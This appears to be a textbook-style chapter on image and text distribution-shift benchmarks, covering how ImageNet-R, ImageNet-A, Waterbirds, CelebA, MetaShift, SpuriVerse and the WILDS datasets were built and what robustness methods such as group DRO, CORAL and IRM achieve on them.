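
ImageNet's builders told annotators to exclude paintings and drawings, so such images are an easy way to test models on unfamiliar input. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether networks rely on local texture and colour or on overall shape. The dataset matches the ImageNet validation set in classes and approximate size.

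ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, covers a wider range of styles. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched for class names combined with words such as "origami", "tattoo" and "toy", mainly on Flickr. Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results and graduate students checked them. The team chose 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, so that mistakes would be serious. They also added drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and one class with the wrong pictures. Because the two sets overlap, a model's success on both is not independent evidence.

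A ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152, scored 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet images of the 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. A smaller drop does not always mean higher accuracy on ImageNet-R, however. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small worst-case distortions, reduced the drop from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because accuracy on ordinary images fell to 74.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R also fell, to 31.4%.

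### Images chosen because a model failed

ImageNet-A also has 200 classes, but its images are ordinary photos. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, made it by *adversarial filtration*, which means keeping only examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Their dragonfly class shows how this worked:

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photos from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife.
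2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on the photos and deleted any that either one recognized or gave more than a 15% chance of being a dragonfly. This left 8,925.
3. They limited how often any one confusion, such as dragonfly with another particular class, could appear. This left 1,452.
4. They picked 80 clear photos by hand.

A low score for ResNet-50 is thus built into the test, and the drop doesn't measure how often the network fails on dragonflies. Other networks failed too, which is more informative. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored about 2%, compared with roughly 90% on ordinary images of the same classes. The graduate students who built the set estimated human accuracy at about 90%, so people can recognize most of the photos.

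Filtering also affects comparisons between models. If two models each recognize 80% of the unfiltered photos, one that makes exactly the same mistakes as ResNet-50 scores zero on the filtered set, while one that makes unrelated mistakes scores about 80%. A model's ImageNet-A score therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much its mistakes differ from ResNet-50's. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were collected without using any model's answers.

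The gains in accuracy from changing a ResNet-50 show how little one set can stand in for another:

| Change | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Training on images repainted in artistic styles | 5.4 points | 0.1 points |
| AugMix (training on mixtures of altered images) | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labeled images | 1.1 points | 9.2 points |
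| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 5.2 points | 3.9 points |

Artistic training images help with artistic test images, which is unsurprising, but they do almost nothing for difficult photos.

### Shift, difficulty and label errors

A model can score lower on a new test set because the distribution has changed, because the images are harder for people too, or because the labels count correct answers as mistakes. Human scores help separate these causes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Careful people can apparently identify objects that hurried workers skip, so ImageNetV2's lower selection frequencies don't necessarily mean that people can't recognize its images. On ObjectNet, seven annotators averaged around 95% in a preliminary test, although Borji judged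 many of the photos hard even for people.

How difficult an image is for a model also depends on the model's training data. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and three newer test sets for it. The researchers trained several copies of a network and gave each image a "confusion score", which is high when the copies' average prediction is spread over many classes. The newer sets had more high-scoring images, and these accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Many showed odd colours or backgrounds, or planes without visible wings or tails. Such images are harder largely because the training set has few like them, so difficulty and distribution shift are partly the same thing.

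Label problems are easier to separate in principle. Many photos show several ImageNet objects but have only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models, allowing each model as many guesses per image as the image has valid labels. This substantially reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and they conclude that much of the reported drop is an artefact of scoring.

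That conclusion seems too strong if it rests on ImageNetV2 having more such photos. They cite an estimate, based on 1,000 images from each set, that 30.0% of ImageNet's validation images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2's have several valid labels. If accuracy within each type of image stayed the same, this 4.4-point increase could lower overall accuracy by at most 4.4 points. The rest of the drop would have to come from differences within each type, such as the labeled object being less prominent in the new photos.

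Incomplete labels also affect the in-distribution comparison. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the original validation images and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller than those measured with the old labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) notes that such relabeling also reveals images with no correct label.

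### Recent models

The accuracies above come from models released by 2021 and don't show how well a 2026 model would perform. Models trained on very large collections of web images have since scored much higher, especially on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Researchers still use these sets to compare conventional ImageNet models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran 109 such models on all five sets to test methods that predict a model's accuracy without labels. These methods ranked models well when the images had artificial damage such as noise or blur, but generally failed on natural shifts.

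Small differences between the strongest models are less reliable. A one-point lead on ImageNetV2 can be within the margin of error, and some of the models' remaining mistakes are due to faulty labels. Estimates of human accuracy, about 90% on ImageNet-A and 95% on ObjectNet, suggest a similar limit on those test sets. Above it, a higher score may reflect agreement with doubtful labels more than better recognition.

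## Misleading correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA

The new ImageNet test sets change many things at once, so a drop in accuracy rarely shows which feature a model relied on. Waterbirds and CelebA each centre on one known feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. In Waterbirds the feature is the background behind the bird, and in CelebA it is the person's gender.

Researchers call this feature the *attribute* and combine it with the label to form groups. Two labels and two attribute values give four groups, including waterbirds on land. All four groups appear in the training data, but in very unequal numbers, so this is a subpopulation shift, and the main score is worst-group accuracy.

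### How Waterbirds is made

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from the bird photographs in CUB, which come with an outline of each bird, and the scenes in Places.

1. They labeled each bird as a waterbird if its species is a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull or a mallard, and as a landbird otherwise.
2. They cut each bird out of its photo along the outline.
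3. They pasted it onto water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).
4. In the training set, they gave 95% of each type of bird the matching background and 5% the other one.
5. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each type on each background, to have enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

*ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four training groups:

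| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Waterbirds images are composites that place birds against backgrounds where they were not photographed. Sagawa and colleagues chose how strongly bird type correlates with background.

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on entire groups. On data with the training proportions, a model that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right about the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, for an average accuracy of 95.0% (4,555 of 4,795 images). Its accuracy would be zero on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

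Real models do better than this, but they have the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and got 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, its errors lower the average by only about half a point.

Sagawa and colleagues compute the 97.3% average by weighting each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data, so it is an in-distribution score. It isn't a plain average over the test images, half of which have the "wrong" background.

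### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA uses real photographs. It is a collection of celebrity faces with labels for many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label to predict and gender, which CelebA records as male or female, as the attribute. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the training group sizes:

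| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

The correlation in CelebA is less direct than in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so a model that used only gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". It would be right for 85% of the photos but wrong about every blond man. Blond men are hard to classify partly because of their gender and partly because blond hair is rare in the data. With ERM, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

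### Minimizing the largest group loss

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy is *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO). Unlike ERM, it calculates the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the network with each example's loss multiplied by its group's weight. It needs the attribute of every training image but not of the test images.

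Group DRO does not work well by itself for large networks, because they can fit every training example. Once the largest group loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Under standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, although on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by adding a strong penalty on large weights or ending training early. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the rare groups first.

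They then tuned both methods and added *upweighting*, which draws training examples from each group equally often. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never".

| | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
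| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points but lowered average accuracy by one to four points. It had no such success in DomainBed, where each group was a whole training domain and the test domain was new, so doing well on the worst training group did not guarantee doing well on the test domain.

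### Simple balancing

Upweighting already performed close to group DRO on the two image datasets. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether such simple methods are enough. The simplest discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images.

| Worst-group accuracy | Needs attribute labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
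|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Sampling classes equally | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| Sampling groups equally | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Discarding until groups are equal | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, balancing the groups matches group DRO within the margin of error. Group DRO is clearly better only on MultiNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negations help with only a small share of the sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and discarding most of the data does more harm than good.

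ERM also scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the original study. Both studies chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, with 50 combinations per method. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. As in DomainBed, much of the apparent progress disappeared when the baseline was well tuned.

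How a model is selected matters more than most differences between methods. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. A method that uses no attribute labels in training can therefore still depend heavily on them in validation.

### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

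Yang and colleagues, in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 algorithms on twelve datasets, in a benchmark called SubpopBench. They separate an input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to write a classifier as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

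The first factor should stay the same between training and test. The other two can mislead a model in four ways:

- *Spurious correlation* (SC): the attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- *Attribute imbalance* (AI): some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- *Class imbalance* (CI): some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- *Attribute generalization* (AG): some attribute values in the test never occur in training.

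The table shows worst-group accuracy for the hardest setting, in which neither the training set nor the validation set has attribute labels. DFR, which had the highest average, keeps the features that ERM learned and retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Without attribute labels, it can balance the data only by class.

| Dataset | Data | Shifts | Largest and smallest training group | ERM | DFR |
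|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | photos | SC, AI, CI | 3,498 and 56 | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | photos | SC, CI | 71,629 and 1,387 | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift | photos | SC | 789 and 196 | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CXRMultisite | chest X-rays | SC, AI, CI | 299,089 and 574 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | AI, CI | 51,606 and 506 | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | AI | 68,575 and 7,846 | 68.6% | 67.1% |
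| MIMICNotes | clinical notes | CI | 8,359 and 676 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| CivilComments | online comments | AI, CI | 31,282 and 1,003 | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | sentence pairs | AI | 67,376 and 1,521 | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| NICO++ | photos | AI, CI, AG | 811 and 0 | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG | photos | AG | no attribute labels | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Living17 | photos | AG | no attribute labels | 27.7% | 26.3% |

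Yang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalization. The evidence on spurious correlations is weaker than this suggests. DFR gained ten points or more on four datasets, all of which have class imbalance, and three points or less on the other eight. On MetaShift, the only dataset with a spurious correlation and none of the other problems, DFR did slightly worse than ERM. Balancing the classes may help mainly on datasets where they are unbalanced.

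The 89.0% on Waterbirds may also be partly due to how the dataset is built. DFR normally retrains the last layer on validation images, and in the Waterbirds validation set each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. Balancing the classes in that set therefore balances the groups too, without attribute labels. Field data would rarely come with such a validation set.

Yang and colleagues found a partial answer to the problem of choosing a model, which is to pick the one with the highest accuracy on its worst *class*. This needs no attribute labels. On six datasets, the worst-group accuracy of models chosen this way was an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below for models chosen by average accuracy.

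They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which means that more of their positive answers were wrong. This can happen in CelebA because its test set contains 180 blond men and 7,535 men who are not blond, as Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *HSFM*. A model that is right for 90% of each group would have an excellent worst-group accuracy of 90%. It would correctly identify 162 blond men but also call about 750 other men blond, so fewer than one in five of the men it calls blond would be.

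### When the attribute is known in advance

Someone who knows that the background is misleading can nearly solve Waterbirds by balancing the backgrounds. In most real problems, nobody has listed the misleading features, and there may be dozens. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ask whether these benchmarks reflect a real problem and note that success with so few images may mean the tasks are too easy.

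Group DRO can keep most of its benefit even when the attribute is known only roughly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and someone who had not suspected gender would have had no reason to include it.

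Success on one known attribute is also weak evidence of success on other datasets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that Waterbirds and CelebA did well on their three tests of a benchmark's validity, which some benchmarks failed. But DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++. This contrast depends on the setting, since without attribute labels DFR is ahead of ERM on both datasets in the table above.

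The objection is therefore strongest against results that use attribute labels. These results show that a model can learn to ignore a feature somebody has already identified, but not that a method can discover the feature. Ignoring a known feature is still useful, for instance when a hospital knows that its scanners leave marks on the images.

The two benchmarks are also becoming less able to distinguish between methods. Yazdan Parast and colleagues reach a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA without attribute labels in training, though they use them in validation and train on a class-balanced subset of CelebA. Four methods in their CelebA comparison are within one point of each other, a difference of about two of the 180 photos of blond men. With so few images, the 95% margin of error on a single score is more than four points. Yu and colleagues nevertheless use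 the same 180 photos as the entire CelebA test set in ODP-Bench.

### Many contexts in MetaShift

Liang and Zou (2022) replaced the single attribute with thousands of contexts in *MetaShift*. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photos in which annotators had labeled every object. For each class, such as cats, they made one set of photos for every other object or setting, such as "cat with sink". They dropped sets with too few images, which left 12,868 sets across 410 classes.

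They also estimated how far apart the sets are. The overlap between two sets $X$ and $Y$ is the number of photos they share divided by the size of the smaller set, $|X \cap Y| / \min(|X|, |Y|)$. Sets with high overlap are neighbours in a graph, and the distance between two sets depends on their positions in it. Researchers can then keep the test set fixed and increase the shift by choosing more distant training sets.

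In one experiment, the test set was 129 photos of dogs with shelves. The training cats always came from photos with sofas and beds, while the training dogs came from increasingly distant contexts. ERM's accuracy fell from 84.4% at a distance of 0.44 to 60.5%, 35.7% and finally 24.0% at a distance of 1.43. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had probably learned to treat indoor scenes as evidence of a cat. In all four such tasks, ERM beat four specialized methods at the smallest distance. At the largest distance, the best of them always beat ERM, but no single method won all four tasks.

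Later papers use the name MetaShift for different tests. The SubpopBench version compares cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, with every group present in training. Yazdan Parast and colleagues test only on shelf photos, which are absent from training, so theirs is a domain generalization task. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 82.1% on the SubpopBench version and 64.1% on the shelf photos, but the two scores are not comparable.

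### Correlations found from models' own errors

MetaShift still depends on the objects that annotators labeled. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and learn from such large web collections that nobody can list all the correlations in them. They built it in five steps:

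1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation might explain, and human annotators checked its 1,717 suggestions and kept 194.
3. For each of these, they wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. For example, a person may hold an umbrella under a sunny sky, which tempts a model to answer that it is raining.
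4. They generated ten images from each description.
5. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

All fifteen models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 original questions, scoring 15.3% to 37.9% compared with 40.7% for guessing. On random questions from the same sources, they scored 64.0% to 85.5%. As with ImageNet-A, the way the questions were selected makes a low score for GPT-4o inevitable, but the other models' low scores show that many of the same features mislead models from different companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how a current model would do.

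Adding a warning about misleading features to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training helped more. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on the others, where its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%.

They suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. A simpler possibility is that it learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every training example. That could explain why its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced this drop to about seven points, but accuracy on the unseen correlations then reached only 64.8%.

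## WILDS and its splits by hospital, camera, region and user

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from practical work in fields such as medicine, conservation and software, with domains based on recorded metadata. Koh and colleagues built it for situations where the misleading features aren't known in advance, unlike in Waterbirds, whose builders chose the misleading backgrounds themselves. For example, when a hospital starts using a tumor classifier from elsewhere, its tissue slides may differ from the training slides in stain, scanner and patients all at once.

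Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to select the datasets, using three criteria. First, models trained in the ordinary way had to perform much worse under the shift, which ruled out several realistic candidates. Second, the split and the score had to match a problem that people in the field face. Third, the data had to offer *leverage*, meaning information a model could use to learn to handle the shift. Each dataset therefore has several training domains and labels each example with its domain. For example, a model trained on slides from three hospitals might learn that the exact shade of the stain doesn't matter.

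| Dataset | Input | What the model predicts | Domain | Number of domains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera-trap photo | animal species | camera | 323 | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | patch of a tissue slide | whether it contains tumor | hospital | 5 | accuracy |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received | experimental batch | 51 | accuracy |
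| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule | results of 128 laboratory tests | scaffold (a cluster of molecules with similar structure) | 120,084 | average precision |
| GlobalWheat | photo of a wheat field from above | position of each wheat head | imaging session (one place, time and sensor) | 47 | accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | online comment | whether it is toxic | identity mentioned, combined with the label | 16 | worst-group accuracy |
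| FMoW | satellite image | type of building or land use | year and world region | 16 × 5 | accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | wealth of the area | country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | correlation with survey data, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| Amazon | product review | star rating | user | 2,586 | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | 8,421 | accuracy on class and method names |

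The first five datasets are domain generalization tasks, CivilComments is a subpopulation shift, and the last four combine the two. On Amazon, for example, all the test users are new, and the score is the model's accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. On PovertyMap, the test countries are new, but urban and rural areas appear in both training and test. PovertyMap may also contain some concept shift. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof suggests a wealthier household than a thatched one, but Koh and colleagues note that it may suggest a poorer one in other countries.

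### Four splits in detail

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 129,809 photos from 243 cameras | 14,961 photos from 32 other cameras | 42,791 photos from 48 further cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital | 85,054 patches from a fifth hospital |
| FMoW | 76,863 images from before 2013 | 19,915 images from 2013 to 2015 | 22,108 images from 2016 or later |
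| CivilComments | 269,038 comments | 45,180 comments on other articles | 133,782 comments on further articles |

iWildCam poses the same problem as Beery and colleagues' twenty cameras, with 182 classes and cameras in several countries. The split assigns cameras to the three sets at random. A further 15,468 photos come from the training cameras but from different days, and they supply the in-distribution scores. Photos from one burst always stay in the same set.

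For each species, the F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the species' photos that the model finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. *Macro F1* is the average of these scores across species, so a rare cat counts as much as the "empty" class, which makes up about a third of the photos. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered species are rare and often matter most. With ERM, macro F1 falls from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones, while accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Part of the fall in macro F1 may come from the scoring, since each test set's score covers only the species that appear in it.

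Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A patch is labelled as tumor if its central area contains any tumor tissue, and half the patches in each set have this label. Koh and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing the hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive. The in-distribution score is probably too high, because it uses held-out patches from the same 30 slides as the training set. Neighbouring patches also overlap at the edges, so a model may be tested on tissue that it has partly seen.

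FMoW has 62 categories of building and land use. The test images show different locations from the training images, but all five world regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every set. Africa and Oceania have the least training data.

In CivilComments, the domains depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. Crowd workers marked each comment as toxic or not and recorded mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Dividing the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The division by label matters because a filter could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly blocking harmless comments about one and letting through abuse of the other. The smallest test group, toxic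 comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments.

### Harder data or shifted data

A model trained on photos of wheat in Europe does worse on photos from North America and Australia. This may be partly because wheat heads are harder to tell apart where farmers plant more densely. If so, a model trained on local photos would also make more errors there, and the shift would not account for all of the drop.

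Write $s(A, B)$ for the score of a model trained on distribution $A$ and tested on distribution $B$. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

$$s(A,A) - s(A,B) = \underbrace{s(A,A) - s(B,B)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{s(B,B) - s(A,B)}_{\text{shift}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model trained to find apples in orchard photos from region A finds 90% of the apples in new photos from A and 65% in photos from region B, a drop of 25 points. Leaves hide more of the fruit in B, and a model trained on just as many photos from B finds only 75% of the apples there. The shift therefore accounts for 10 points of the drop, and the greater difficulty of B's photos accounts for the other 15. A third model, trained on equal numbers of photos from both regions, finds 88% in A and 72% in B.

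Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution score. In the orchard example, they give five different drops:

| Comparison | In-distribution score | Shifted score | Drop | Datasets that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test: train on B, test on B | 75% | 65% | 10 | none |
| Mixed-to-test: train on both, test on B | 72% | 65% | 7 | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
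| Train-to-train: train on A, test on A | 90% | 65% | 25 | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Random split: train on both, test on both | 80% | 65% | 15 | OGB-MolPCBA |
| Average: train on both, compare the average with the worst region | 80% | 72% | 8 | CivilComments, Amazon |

Test-to-test isolates the shift but needs as many labeled examples from the test domains as the normal training set contains, and none of the ten datasets has that many. Mixed-to-test keeps the test data fixed and replaces only part of the training data. It tends to understate the effect of the shift because the model has to fit both distributions at once. The other three comparisons are easier to run but don't control for difficulty.

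Train-to-train works well enough when a random draw has assigned many domains to training and test, as in iWildCam and Py150, because neither set should then be much harder. Camelyon17 does not meet this condition, with five hospitals and a test hospital picked for its unusual look. Koh and colleagues therefore also ran a mixed-to-test comparison, in which they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. The table gives both comparisons for four datasets:

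| | Train-to-train | Mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 to 51.2 (drop of 25.9) | 63.3 to 49.6 (drop of 13.7) |
| FMoW | 58.3 to 32.3 (drop of 26.0) | 48.6 to 32.3 (drop of 16.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 to 70.3 (drop of 22.9) | 82.9 to 71.0 (drop of 11.9) |
| PovertyMap | 0.57 to 0.45 (drop of 0.12) | 0.60 to 0.45 (drop of 0.15) |

On GlobalWheat, FMoW and Camelyon17, controlling for the test data removes between a third and a half of the drop. The true effect of the shift on these datasets probably lies between the drops measured with and without the control, especially on Camelyon17, where a single slide gives the model little chance to learn what the new hospital's tissue looks like. On PovertyMap the drop is slightly larger with the control, but by less than the usual variation between runs.

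Comparing the two wheat models within each imaging session also separates the difficulty of the photos from the effect of the shift. At one site in Arizona, even the mixed model scored only 35% and 49% in two sessions, because the photos have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat heads. In a Kansas session, the mixed model scored 73% and the Europe-trained model 49%, so the photos were unfamiliar to the Europe-trained model but not especially hard. In a Canadian session, the two models scored about the same, 78% and 77%.

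### How much ordinary training loses

The next table gives the official ERM results. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 (0.9) | 27.2 (0.3) | 7.2 |
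| GlobalWheat | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) | 36.2 |
| FMoW | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) | 18.1 |
| Py150 | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) | 7.5 |

Every dataset shows a clear drop in performance, because this was a condition for selection. Ranking the datasets by the size of the drop would mean little, because they differ in how they are scored and in what is compared. The 36-point drop on CivilComments, for instance, is the gap between the average score and the score on the worst of 16 groups. Some of that gap may be due to people disagreeing more about whether comments on certain identities are toxic. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training on one identity at a time because the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example,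 make up less than 4% of the training data.

Camelyon17 has by far the largest spread between runs. Runs that differ only in their *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, have a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten runs on this dataset, compared with five on CivilComments and three on most others. The standard error of the mean is about two points with ten runs, but would be nearly four with three, which is larger than many published improvements.

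More runs don't make up for the small number of hospitals. ERM scored 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, so with a different test hospital the drop might have been eight points instead of 23. The validation score is slightly inflated, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when it peaked. PovertyMap handles this problem better because each of its five runs uses a different set of test countries, so its standard deviation includes differences between countries.

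### CORAL, IRM and group DRO

Koh and colleagues then tested whether three methods that use the domain labels could reduce the drops. Group DRO, described above for Waterbirds, minimizes the loss on the worst training domain. CORAL and IRM add a penalty to the ordinary loss.

CORAL (correlation alignment) pushes the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every domain. For each domain $d$, it computes the mean $\mu_d$ and the covariance matrix $C_d$ of the features in the network's last layer. Up to constant factors, the penalty for two domains $a$ and $b$ is

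$$\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \lVert C_a - C_b \rVert_F^2,$$

which is zero when the means and covariances agree. If photos from one camera produce "green" features much more often than photos from another, CORAL discourages the network from using those features. This can also do harm. If one camera really does see more deer, features that detect deer should differ between the two cameras, and the penalty works against them.

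IRM (invariant risk minimization) allows the features to differ in frequency, as long as the same classifier is best in every domain. To test this, the method multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor $w$ and measures whether a value other than 1 would lower the loss $R_d$ in any domain:

$$\sum_d \left[ R_d(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_d(w f)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

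Suppose a rocky slope predicts bobcats well at one camera and badly at another. If a model relies on the slope, its predictions will be underconfident at the first camera and overconfident at the second, so the derivative is not zero and the model incurs a penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

| Out-of-distribution score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
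| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (full test set) | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
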